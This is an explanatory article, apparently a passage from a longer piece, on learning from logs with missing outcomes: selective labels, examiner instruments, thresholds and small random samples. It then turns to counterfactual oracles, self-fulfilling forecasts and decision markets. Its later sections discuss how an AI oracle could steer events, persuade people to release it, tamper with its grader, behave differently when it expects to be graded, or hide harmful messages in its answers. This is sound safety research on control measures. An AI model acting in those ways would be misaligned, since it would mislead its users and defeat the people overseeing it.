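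Setting Γ too low produces false confidence. *Hidden Tails* tested this on LendingClub loans with known outcomes by hiding more than half of the outcomes in a way that depended on repayment. The odds of default differed by a factor of up to three between hidden and visible loans. When the analysis assumed no such difference, it ranked every pair of models and got 16 of 120 comparisons wrong. When it allowed for the true factor of three, it ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly and left the other 23 undecided. When it allowed for a factor of less than two, none of the estimated ranges contained the model's true tail risk.

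### Can a log show that one model is better than another?

When outcomes are missing, it can be impossible to tell which of two models is better. In an example adapted from *Hidden Tails*, a log contains outcomes for a quarter of all cases, and the event occurred in half of those. A model that always predicts the event is as accurate on this log as one that never predicts it. But if none of the unseen cases had the event, the first model is wrong in 87.5% of all cases and the second in 12.5%. If all of the unseen cases had the event, the figures are reversed.

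Some comparisons hold whatever the missing outcomes were. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, look for them by assuming the case most favorable to the current rule, in which every missing outcome matches the rule's prediction. If another rule still makes fewer errors in that case, it makes fewer in every other case too.

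Suppose the current rule labels 1,000 defendants with the same recorded features high-risk. If judges released 900 of them and only 90 reoffended, the rule was wrong about 810. Even if all 100 detained defendants would have reoffended, a low-risk label would have been wrong about only 190. If judges had instead released 300 and 60 reoffended, the rule would have been wrong about 240, but the 700 detained defendants might all have reoffended if released. For a single group like this, we can show that the rule is worse than the opposite label only if the recorded outcomes contradict it in more than half of all cases, including those where the defendant was detained.

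The full method searches for a rule that makes fewer errors in each of two groups of people without increasing the difference between the shares it labels high-risk. If the data show that the current rule can be improved in this way, the method constructs one alternative that is better whatever the missing outcomes were. This could be useful in discrimination law, where a court may ask whether a less discriminatory rule would work as well. However, the method needs some recorded outcomes of both types for every kind of case, so it can't be used where a lender refuses everyone below a fixed score. Liu and colleagues have not yet applied it to real data.

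### Learning from decision-makers who differ

Many organizations assign cases to staff more or less at random, and some staff are stricter than others. Suppose that the hotline in the earlier example has two screeners who receive calls at random:

| | Cautious screener | Relaxed screener |
|---|---|---|
| Calls not investigated | 60% | 70% |
| Calls not investigated and reported again, as a share of all calls | 6% | 9% |
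| Possible baseline risk | 6% to 46% | 9% to 39% |

Calls are assigned at random, so both screeners receive the same mix, and the true baseline risk must lie in both of their ranges, between 9% and 39%. The relaxed screener leaves an extra 10% of calls uninvestigated, and these add 3 percentage points to the share reported again. Their risk is therefore 30%, three times the rate among the calls that both screeners leave alone. If the 30% of calls that both investigate are at least this risky, the baseline risk is at least 9% + 0.3 × 30% = 18%, and the log's estimate of 10% is too low.

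Economists call the screener an *instrumental variable*, meaning something that affects the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, used loan examiners in this way. They studied a British lender that charged about 600% interest on first loans averaging just under £300. Its branches assigned new applicants to examiners by rotation, although immigrants went only to examiners of the same background. The method depends on three assumptions:

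- **The examiner affects whether the applicant gets a loan.** The records can confirm this.
- **The examiner affects the lender's profit only through that decision.** This is plausible here because examiners could not change the amount, the interest rate or the repayment schedule.
- **A lenient examiner approves everyone whom a strict one would approve.** This fails if, for example, one examiner is generous to young applicants and another to the self-employed.

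Rambachan and colleagues think the third assumption is particularly unlikely to hold when the instrument is a person. In the hotline example, the 30% estimate for the extra calls depends on that assumption, but the range of 9% to 39% does not.

Dobbie and colleagues found that barely approved immigrants earned the lender £570 more in the long run than barely approved native-born applicants, or nearly four times as much. Barely approved older applicants earned it £347 more than younger ones. The examiners were paid partly according to defaults in the first few months, and the groups performed equally well by that measure. An ordinary regression on the lender's records showed much smaller differences in long-run profit. The gap between the two sets of estimates is not a clean measure of hidden confounding, because the regression compares average borrowers while the instrumental-variable estimates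 compare those at the margin.

The restriction to the margin also limits what a new model can learn. The lender refused everyone below a minimum credit score before an examiner could decide, so comparing examiners gives no information about those applicants. Above the minimum, the most lenient examiner lent to some people whom stricter colleagues would have refused, so the outcomes of those loans are known. The researchers used that examiner's loans to test a machine learning model of long-run profit, and estimated that the model would have earned the lender 21% more per applicant than the examiners' decisions did.

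### Comparing people on either side of a threshold

When staff strictly follow a threshold, their unrecorded impressions can't affect the decision. For example, a clinic might refer every patient with a risk score of at least 10% to a prevention program and refer nobody else. Patients with scores of 9.9% and 10.1% are nearly alike, so the outcomes of those just below the threshold show what would have happened to those just above it without a referral. Statisticians call this comparison a *regression discontinuity*.

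Retraining the model makes it harder to compare patients by score. A patient who scores 10% under this year's model may be quite unlike one who scored 10% last year, and this year's model depends on what happened to last year's patients. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) therefore calculate what each patient would have scored under earlier versions of the model and threshold, then compare patients whose whole sets of scores are similar. This works only if expected outcomes change smoothly with the scores and the clinic can still run its old models on new patients.

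In one test of the design on simulated patients, a clinic adjusted its threshold after every 100 patients to keep referrals near 30%, and the threshold rose from 10% to about 18%. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points (95% interval 19.3 to 28.8), while the true effect was 24.7. In another simulation, it estimated that a drug lowered cholesterol by 2.0 mg/dL, while the true reduction was 1.7.

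Every simulated referral followed the threshold. Real staff often make exceptions, as supervisors in Allegheny County do, and their reasons may be missing from the log. The comparison is also informative only near the threshold. A clinic that always refers patients above 18% cannot use it to estimate the untreated risk of a patient who scores 40%. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues' moving threshold helps a little, since patients who score between 10% and 18% are referred at first but not later.

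### Adding a small random sample

Suppose a lender has the same numbers as the hotline. It grants 60% of applications, 10% of its borrowers default, and 30% of the applicants it refuses would default if they got a loan. From its log alone, the lender can tell only that the default rate would be between 6% and 46% if every applicant got a loan. A few random decisions can narrow that range, which a larger log can't do.

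Now suppose the lender approves 100 randomly chosen applicants whom it would otherwise refuse, and 30 of them default. The estimated default rate for all applicants is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 22%. The lender could instead ignore its log and approve a random sample of all applicants, but it would need about 440 of them for the same precision, including about 176 it would normally refuse. The log already records repayment by the applicants the lender normally approves, so using it means making about 76 fewer risky loans.

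Testing whether the log is misleading takes even fewer loans than correcting it. If 20 applicants were approved at random and there were no hidden confounding, about 2 would default. The chance of 6 or more defaults would be about 1%, so seeing that many would be strong evidence that the log is misleading.

A hundred loans are too few to train a new model with many features, but they are enough to adjust an existing one. In this example, the odds of default among refused applicants are 3.9 times as high as predicted from the log. The lender could multiply the predicted odds for every refused applicant by 3.9, which would raise a prediction of 5% to 17% and one of 20% to 49%. This assumes the missing facts matter equally for all kinds of applicants. The lender can check this assumption by drawing separate random samples from a few broad groups.

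If each extra outcome is expensive, the lender should choose carefully which ones to reveal. *Hidden Tails* gives a rule that favors cases where the possible range of risk is wide and the model's loss depends heavily on the outcome. In the test with hidden LendingClub outcomes, revealing about 16% of them by this rule removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about a model's tail risk, compared with 16% when the same number were chosen at random.

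That comparison understates the value of random selection because the calculation uses each revealed outcome only to settle that case and keeps the original limits for all the others. When the selection is random, the revealed cases also provide evidence about the rest, which is how 100 loans narrowed the lender's range from 40 percentage points to about 7. A lender can still favor the most informative applicants by giving them a higher chance of random selection and weighting the results to account for the unequal chances.

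The LendingClub test was also easier than the lender's real problem, because the loans already existed and the researcher only had to uncover their outcomes.

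## Does scoring an oracle only on erased answers stop it from steering events?

A hospital's risk score changes outcomes only through the care it prompts. Researchers worry about a worse problem with oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. If training rewards an oracle for accuracy and people act on what it says, it can earn more reward by giving self-fulfilling answers. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a trusted oracle that predicts a company's shares will be worthless in a week. Investors abandon the company, it goes bankrupt, and the oracle gets full reward for a correct answer.

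Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their random erasures to remove this reward.

### Why a reward for accuracy can backfire

A *proper scoring rule* grades forecasts in such a way that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really expect. Suppose the forecast is o, the quantity turns out to be F, and the score is −(F − o)². The expected score is

−Var(F) − (E(F) − o)².

If the forecaster can't affect F, the first term is fixed and the second is highest when o = E(F), so the forecaster scores best by reporting what it actually expects. But if people read the forecast and react, the variance and the average of F can both depend on o. The forecaster can then improve its score by choosing a forecast that makes F more predictable.

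Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts the chance of a bank run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the example, a forecast of p leads to a run with probability

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected squared error |
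|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three of these forecasts are self-confirming, but none has the smallest error. The AI scores best by announcing that a run is certain, which is slightly inaccurate because the announcement makes a run very likely but not certain. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming. For yes-or-no questions, a designer can make the inaccuracy as small as desired, but only with a scoring rule that punishes errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this.

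Ordinary training doesn't directly reward a model for changing outcomes, because it compares each answer with a recorded outcome and treats that outcome as fixed. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways in which steering could arise anyway:

- The model may search through possible answers and choose the one with the highest expected score.
- Developers or markets may select among many models, and so favor those whose answers happen to make events predictable.
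- A model trained only on historical data may behave differently once its answers can affect events.
- Developers may adopt a training method that doesn't work by gradual adjustment to each error.

### The erasure design

Armstrong and O'Rourke's procedure has four steps:

1. Someone asks about a quantity F that a machine will be able to measure later, such as a share price in three months. The oracle answers o.
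2. A random draw decides, with some small probability ε, whether to erase the answer.
3. If the answer survives, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.
4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and gives the oracle a score of S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule.

The reward is therefore

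R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure, E, happens and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for answering o is

(1 − ε) × 0 + ε × E[S(F, o) | E].

The draw does not depend on the answer, so ε has no effect on which answer is best. After an erasure nobody has read o, so the average and variance of F are the same whatever the oracle answered. This restores the condition that a proper scoring rule needs. The best answer is

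o = E(F | E),

the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

An answer can influence readers only if it is not erased, and in that case the oracle's reward is zero whatever the readers do. To test the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that some message would persuade people to release it, after which it would collect the maximum possible reward. An ordinary oracle that maximizes reward would send that message. In the erasure design, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero by the time anyone reads the message. If the draw erases the message, nobody reads it, and the oracle's only reward is the message's score as a forecast.

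The erased target exists even when no published forecast can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. There are many cases if and only if policymakers don't impose distancing, so every published forecast is wrong. If policymakers would do nothing without a forecast, the erased target is 100%, which is correct if nobody sees it.

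The design works only for questions that a machine can grade. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment even when the answer is erased, because otherwise there is no result to score the answer against.

### The company example

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the design with companies whose profits respond to published forecasts. If a company would earn 6 when nobody reads the forecast, its profit after a published forecast of o is

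0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o = 4.2 + 0.6o.

An oracle trained on erased answers predicts 6. When people read that prediction, the profit rises to 7.8. A self-confirming forecast has to satisfy o = 4.2 + 0.6o, which gives 10.5. Naive updating on published results would lead there step by step:

| Training data | Forecast | Profit once published | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased answers only | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
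| Results of publishing 6 | 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| Results of publishing 7.8 | 8.88 | 9.53 | 0.65 |
| Limit of further retraining | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

The experiment used 26 fictional companies whose unread profits were the whole numbers from 0 to 25. The oracle, a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, predicted a company's profit from its name and learned only from erased predictions. Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted its mean squared error against the number of erasures. The error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on published ones. Once the network has learned the unread profits perfectly, each published prediction is off by 30% of the company's unread profit. If each company comes up equally often, the error on published predictions should level off at about 19.

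The curves show that the network learned the intended quantity. They provide little evidence about manipulation, because a network this simple could not have planned to influence investors under any reward. The experiment also counts only erased episodes, so the curves don't show how long it takes to collect them. With a 1% chance of erasure, collecting 1,000 training examples takes about 100,000 questions.

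### Erasure as ordinary training on a random sample

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, arrived at a similar idea while looking for a way to supervise machines that make many fast decisions using little human labor. His Arbital post *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that flips a biased coin before each decision. If the coin comes up heads, which happens perhaps 0.001% of the time, the system consults a human. Otherwise, it predicts what the human would have said if the coin had come up heads, and acts on that prediction. A system that makes a million decisions a day would consult a human about 10 times a day, so the human could spend hours on each case.

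In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano explains that counterfactual oversight is close to ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. Developers usually collect these examples before deploying the model, so the examples may become outdated or differ from the cases the model handles in use. In counterfactual oversight, they instead label a random sample of the cases that arise in use, and choose the sample only after the model has acted. If the model can't predict the choice, the training cases can't differ noticeably from the others.

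Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, interprets Armstrong and O'Rourke's design in the same way. An erasure means that the current question has become a training example. As with a randomized holdout, the outcome forms without the model's influence, and a steady supply of new examples lets the model adjust as the world changes. Dai nevertheless disputes that the design is safe, partly because the oracle may give very bad answers while it is adjusting.

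People who have discussed the design also disagree about how training should treat answers that aren't erased. Some think giving these answers a reward of zero doesn't affect what the oracle learns, or at worst slows its learning. Others think the zeros can mislead the oracle, so training should skip those episodes.

Both views can be right, depending on the learning method. If the method multiplies each error by I_E, a surviving answer causes no adjustment to the model, which is the same as skipping it. But a system that learns by trial and error may record each zero as a result, and with the score −(F − o)², zero is also the best possible grade. At a 1% erasure rate, an answer tried 20 times has an 82% chance of never having been graded, in which case its record is the same as a perfect answer's. Skipping surviving answers avoids this confusion without changing which answer is best.

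### Where the design cuts the causal path

A *causal influence diagram* uses arrows to show how a system's decisions affect the world and the system's reward. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) gives a test for steering based on these diagrams. An oracle has an incentive to influence the world if a path of arrows leads from the world to the oracle's reward, and it has the ability to do so if a path leads from its answer to the world.

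| | Can the answer affect the world? | Can the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Erasure design, answer read | Yes | No |
| Erasure design, answer erased | No | Yes |

The ordinary oracle has both the incentive and the ability. In the erasure design, the random draw always removes one of them.

Everitt and colleagues represent the same idea with a diagram that contains two copies of the world. People read the oracle's answer in only one copy, and the reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads it. They assume that the oracle understands how its situation works and acts as if it were maximizing its reward. They acknowledge that the reward is a kind of fiction after training, when the system no longer receives any, but argue that the diagram is still useful if treating the system as a reward maximizer predicts its behavior.

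Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes an oracle that needs no real erasures. The oracle learns a model of how the world works, then uses that model to choose the answer that would best predict events if people always saw a blank screen. In the real world, the screen displays that answer every time.

This avoids the need to withhold answers but creates the same difficulty as relying on logged decisions. If real users always receive an answer, the oracle has no direct evidence of what they would do without one. Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them nothing about the present one. However, those occasions may differ in other ways. Holtman describes Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures as a kind of exploration that supplies the missing evidence.

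### When people read another oracle's answer

The derivation assumes that an erasure leaves people without an answer, but users who need one may ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then learn to predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

In the company example, suppose that each oracle's answer has a 10% chance of being erased and that users ask a second oracle only if the first answer is erased. The second oracle learns only from cases in which both answers are erased, so it predicts 6. The first learns from all the cases in which its own answer is erased. In 90% of those, people read the second oracle's forecast of 6 and the profit is 7.8. In the other 10%, both answers are erased and the profit is 6. The first oracle therefore learns to predict the average, 7.62, instead of 6.

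If users keep asking identical oracles until an answer survives, every question ends with a published forecast. Training then leads to the self-confirming answer of 10.5, just as it would without erasures. In the bank-run example, the forecast would settle at 10% after retraining if it started below 60%, and at 90% if it started above. A ban on asking again would prevent this, but Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein point out in a 2023 post that users might rephrase the question or break it into parts. The operator would have to recognize these variants as the same question and refuse to answer them until the outcome was known.

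Separate organizations can create the same problem even if each asks its question only once. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each use such an oracle to forecast semiconductor prices. When one company erases its forecast, people can still read the other's. Each oracle therefore learns from prices that the other's forecasts have influenced.

Suppose two companies each erase 1% of their forecasts independently, and investors react to one published forecast as strongly as to two. Both forecasts are erased in only one of every 100 cases that each oracle learns from. In the company example, both oracles would end up predicting about 10.4, almost the same as the self-confirming 10.5.

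The companies could avoid this by using the same random draw, so that both forecasts disappeared at once. But rivals may not agree to that, and the arrangement would have to include every influential oracle. Another option is to ask about a world in which nobody can build an oracle. Hudson and Treutlein note that nobody knows how to train for that, because no random draw can produce such a world. They also suggest replacing an erased forecast with the output of a much simpler forecaster, which would keep people from looking for a substitute.

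### Predicting or influencing the draw

The oracle must not be able to tell in advance whether people will read its answer. If it knew they would, any answer it gave would score zero, so it would have no reason to be accurate. A system with some other aim could also give good forecasts when it expected to be graded and manipulative ones when it expected to be read. Christiano's guarantee fails in this case, because the graded answers would no longer resemble the ones people read.

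The derivation also fails if the answer can affect the chance of erasure. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. An oracle that is right 90% of the time has an expected score of 0.8 if its answer is erased and zero if it isn't, so it can raise its expected score by making erasure more likely. The score −(F − o)² is never above zero, so an oracle scored that way gains by making erasure less likely.

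To prevent both problems, the operator can store the answer first and then make the draw with a device that the oracle can neither observe nor affect. Christiano thinks most present uses don't need a cryptographically secure random number generator, but that it is worth knowing a robust solution exists for extreme cases. People must also follow the draw. If an operator reads an especially important answer before erasing it, that answer can still influence events.

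### Could an oracle gain from later questions?

Shutting the oracle down after each answer limits its reward to one question, but its successors will answer later ones. An oracle that also values success on those later questions could use its current answer to make them easier. Hudson and Treutlein note that such a system gains from a rapid stream of easy questions if it maximizes its total accuracy, and from people no longer asking questions if it minimizes its total errors.

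When few answers are erased, the oracle loses little by this kind of steering. Suppose a manipulative answer would score 1 point less than an honest one if it were erased. At an erasure rate of 1%, giving the manipulative answer would lose the oracle only 0.01 points on average, so any larger expected gain on later questions would outweigh the loss. An erasure rate of 20% would raise the average loss to 0.2 points, but people would never see a fifth of the answers.

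Whether we get such an oracle depends on the training method. One commenter on Dai's post imagined a method that keeps a model unchanged after each success and replaces its parameters with random ones after each failure. Over a long time, this favors models that arrange their own future successes, even though the method checks only the current question.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, instead adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the current question, so it tends to remove behavior that sacrifices accuracy now for accuracy on later questions. Commenters on the post agreed that most common methods optimize performance within each episode, but disagreed about whether a trained system might still develop longer-term aims, for instance because such aims are simpler to learn.

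Even an oracle concerned with a single question could cause trouble if it treated its own choice as evidence about what similar systems choose. It might then give a slightly worse answer because doing so would imply that other copies were also giving answers that helped it. Hudson and Treutlein hope that training would produce oracles that consider only the direct effects of their answers, but nobody can yet ensure this.

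### Can a machine grade the answers securely?

The grader has to be a machine, because a person would have to read the erased answer to grade it. The machine also has to be secure. The mathematics uses the true value of F, but a real oracle receives whatever number the grading computer produces, so an oracle that could alter that computer or its data source could earn a perfect score without predicting anything.

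Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, raised this objection in reply to Dai's post, arguing that making the grader hard to hack is the same problem as confining a powerful AI, since the system may still be looking for ways around its restrictions. Dai replied that a grader could simply store the answer and later calculate its distance from an independently recorded outcome. This leaves fewer opportunities for tampering than a human judge or a complicated program would. Dai later accepted that security also depends on what the trained system is trying to achieve.

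A secure grader can still receive corrupted data. If the oracle predicts that a hostile government or another AI will control the recorded outcomes by the time of grading, the answer that scores best is whatever that party will record. Dai describes how the oracle could then serve the hostile party at its users' expense. Asking questions that several independent sources can answer quickly reduces the danger, because it leaves less time for anyone to take control.

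### What if training produces a different goal?

Scoring an oracle only on erased answers does not solve *inner alignment*, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the intended goal. Training selects a system by its behavior, and systems with different goals can behave identically during training. One might minimize the true distance between its answer and the outcome, while another minimizes the number the grader records. Their answers match until the second has a chance to alter the grade.

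Random erasure helps reveal such a system. If the system can't tell which answers will be graded, its harmful answers are as likely to be erased as any others. Many small manipulations would therefore produce poor scores, and further training would discourage them.

Training on erased answers may not prevent a rare but disastrous answer. With an erasure rate of 1%, there is a 99% chance that people read the first such answer before training has penalized any. The grader also checks only accuracy, so it would miss a harmful message hidden in the wording of a correct forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, prevents such messages by limiting the oracle to a short list of safe answers. But it does not use erasure, so people who read an answer from the list can still act in ways that make it true. An operator could combine the two designs by accepting only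 a number within a plausible range and erasing some of the answers at random.

### Scoring answers that people do read

If an operator needs every answer, other methods can remove part of the incentive to steer. Boeken and colleagues propose scoring a forecast by an estimate of how far it is from the probabilities it brings about. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all get the same perfect expected score, and 100% would get a slightly worse one. The AI would no longer gain by announcing that a run is certain, but it would have no reason to prefer 10% to 90%. The score is also harder to calculate, because a single outcome reveals little about the underlying probability. One way to estimate the squared gap for a yes-or-no question is to multiply the forecast's errors on two independent outcomes, but a particular bank provides only one outcome.

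Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. These forecasts can stay accurate after people read them, if they affect events only through the choice of action. But Hudson explains that a single forecaster may then lie to influence the choice. Suppose that action A has a 50% chance of success and action B has a 25% chance, and that the forecaster is graded by the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If it reports honestly, people choose A, and its expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, people choose B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and its expected score rises to −0.56.

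Hudson's solution uses two forecasters and gives each its own score minus the other's. Making the outcome easier to predict then helps both equally, so neither gains from it. If one understates the chance of success with A, the other can report the true 50%. People who act on the more favorable forecast for each action will choose A, and the honest forecaster will score higher. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which real systems rarely do. In Hudson's experiments in a simple simulated environment, this kind of training prevented models from learning to steer. It also reduced steering that a model had already learned, faster and further than removing the incentive did.

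## Is a forecast for a world that never saw it useful once it is read?

An oracle trained on erased answers estimates what will happen if nobody reads its forecast, but anyone who uses the forecast has read it. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects that the forecast describes the wrong world if the outcome depends on what the reader believes. How much this matters depends on what the reader uses the forecast for.

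A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is useful to a reader who is deciding whether to intervene. An engineer who reads that a levee has a 30% chance of failing this winter if nobody repairs it can weigh that risk against the cost of repairs. The forecast was still useful if the repairs work and the levee holds. Child protection agencies are in a similar position. Coston and colleagues note that these agencies must respond whenever there is significant suspicion that a child is in danger, so their standard practice is to look for the riskiest cases.

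The same answer misleads a reader who needs to prepare for what will happen. In the company example, the oracle predicts a profit of 6, and the profit rises to 7.8 once investors read the prediction. A tax office planning its revenue needs the second figure. If it knows how strongly investors react, it can calculate that figure from the oracle's answer, but it has to keep the result private because publishing it would raise the profit again.

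Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if its best answer is the same whether or not anyone reads it. For example, if investors favor whichever company an oracle names as the most profitable, the company that was already ahead stays ahead. Asking which beach will be emptiest is not top answer preserving, because the crowd goes to the beach the oracle names.

### High risk does not mean high benefit

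Suppose a treatment lowers one patient's risk of a heart attack from 50% to 45% and another's from 20% to 5%. Ranking patients by baseline risk puts the first ahead, although the treatment lowers the second's risk by three times as many percentage points. The table shows what happens with 1,000 patients of each kind if the hospital can treat only 1,000 in total.

| Who gets the treatment | Heart attacks among patients at 50% | Heart attacks among patients at 20% | Total |
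|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| The 1,000 at highest baseline risk | 450 | 200 | 650 |
| A random half of each group | 475 | 125 | 600 |
| The 1,000 who benefit most | 500 | 50 | 550 |

In this example, a perfectly accurate score of baseline risk does worse than random selection. The score would rank patients correctly by benefit if the treatment cut everyone's risk by the same fraction. A drug that halves every risk, for instance, prevents 25 heart attacks per 100 patients in the first group and 10 in the second.

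Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, accept that there can be moral reasons to help the people in most danger first, even if others would benefit more. They also warn that effects are much harder to estimate than baseline risk. In the example, about 2,500 untreated patients are enough to estimate the 50% risk with a standard error of one percentage point. Estimating the 5-point effect with the same standard error, which is a fifth of the effect, takes about 5,000 untreated and 5,000 treated patients. Staff may also ignore the estimates. In a large pilot study that the paper describes, randomly chosen caseworkers had a tool that recommended the employment program with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, and they mostly disregarded it.

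### Forecasting the result of each action

Judging a treatment's benefit takes two forecasts, one with the treatment and one without, and erasure alone doesn't provide both. As Armstrong and O'Rourke warned, an oracle learns about a treatment only if doctors try it when the answer is erased. If they try it only on patients who have run out of other options, the oracle learns only how it works for those patients. The hospital could toss a coin after each erasure to decide whether to give the treatment. With an erasure rate of 1%, 10,000 questions would yield about 50 outcomes with the treatment and 50 without.

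Economists met the same problem in *decision markets*, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Experts forecast the result of each possible action, and a decision-maker uses the forecasts to choose an action. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues give the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market's current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. One expert agrees with the forecast for B but thinks A's should be 70%.

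The market pays experts for improving its forecasts, but the manager can grade only the forecast for the person hired. An honest expert earns nothing, because the manager hires B, whose forecast the expert did not improve. If the expert instead claims that B's chance is only 60%, the manager hires A, and the expert is rewarded for improving A's forecast.

The remedy is to give both developers some chance of being hired and to divide each score by the hired developer's chance of being chosen. The table shows the expert's expected reward, measured as the reduction in squared error.

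| Manager's rule | Honest report (A 70%, B 80%) | False report (A 70%, B 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always hire the favorite | 0 | 0.01 |
| Hire the favorite 95% of the time and divide the scores | 0.01 | −0.03 |

The division works for the same reason as inverse propensity weighting. If the manager takes action a with probability d(a), and the expert expects a score of s(a) for the forecast about it, the total expected score is

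Σ d(a) × s(a) / d(a) = Σ s(a).

The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by influencing the choice. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the manager to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each test. Students will work on every question only if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to questions that are less likely to be graded.

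Chen and colleagues also proved that a decision market can't guarantee honest forecasts without this randomness. Suppose that, after some set of forecasts, the manager would never hire A. Two experts who disagree only about A would then expect the same score from any given report. The same report would be best for both, so the scoring can't reward each for reporting their own belief. This is the overlap condition again, since a forecast about an action that never happens can't be graded.

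### What the randomness costs

Hiring A in 5% of cases lowers the chance that the project finishes on time from 80% to 79.5%. That may be an acceptable loss for a software project, but few doctors would withhold an effective drug from 5% of patients to keep a model's forecasts accurate.

Making the worse choice rarer increases the payments. Suppose the market pays $1,000 per unit of score. In the worst case, experts lower B's forecast from 80% to zero, the manager hires B anyway by chance, and B finishes late. The manager then owes the experts $12,800 if the chance of that hire was 5%, or $64,000 if it was 1%. The amount owed grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

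The manager also has to keep the promise to choose at random. Chen and colleagues admit that hiring the slower developer is "simply not credible behavior". Hudson adds that people may not know exactly how likely they are to choose each action, and that an AI trained this way would need enormous amounts of data if some actions were very rare.

There are several ways to reduce these costs:

- **Cancel plans at random.** Hanson suggests in Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias* that it costs much less to cancel a planned change at random than to make an unplanned one. But this gives no evidence about changes that nobody planned.
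- **Add a random choice to the best one.** Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that a funder who asks an oracle to pick a research project could also fund a random project from the list, and reward the oracle for how much better its choice does. The funder always gets the recommended project but has to pay for two.
- **Pay for a recommendation.** Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can often get a single expert to name the best action without any randomness. For example, an investor could offer a consultant a share of the profit from whichever energy project the consultant recommends. The investor learns what to choose, but gets no reliable forecast for the rejected project.
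- **Score a substitute.** *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes grading forecasts of something that people can observe whichever action they choose. The forecasts are then only as useful as the substitute is informative.

Hudson's contest between two forecasters, described earlier, also lets people always take the best action, but it guarantees accuracy only for that action. A forecast for a rejected action can be wrong, because it affects nobody's score unless it changes the choice. This guarantee is enough for a user who only wants to choose well, but a doctor who wants to tell a patient how much a treatment will help needs accurate forecasts both with and without the treatment.

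### Treating the forecast as an intervention

Scientist AI is a proposed forecasting system that would take the effects of its own answers into account without removing any of them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for such a system in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* but have not yet built one. Its main part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. Training brings these estimates closer to the *Bayesian posterior*, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe given a set of starting assumptions and a fixed set of records.

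The system represents a published forecast as an event that can have consequences. For an event y and background facts x, the Predictor can estimate

Q(y | x, do(answer = q)),

the probability of y if someone sets the published answer to q. The "do" distinguishes setting the answer from merely seeing it. If a careful forecaster announces a 90% chance of a bank run, that is evidence that the bank is weak. If someone simply sets the announcement to 90%, it reveals nothing about the bank's accounts, but it can still frighten depositors.

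A separate program, the Scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a number that remains the Predictor's estimate after allowing for people's reactions:

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

In the earlier bank-run example, 10%, 60% and 90% all qualify. The Scaffold has to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm, which would favor 10%. If no number qualifies, it can publish the one that comes closest. The choice still influences depositors.

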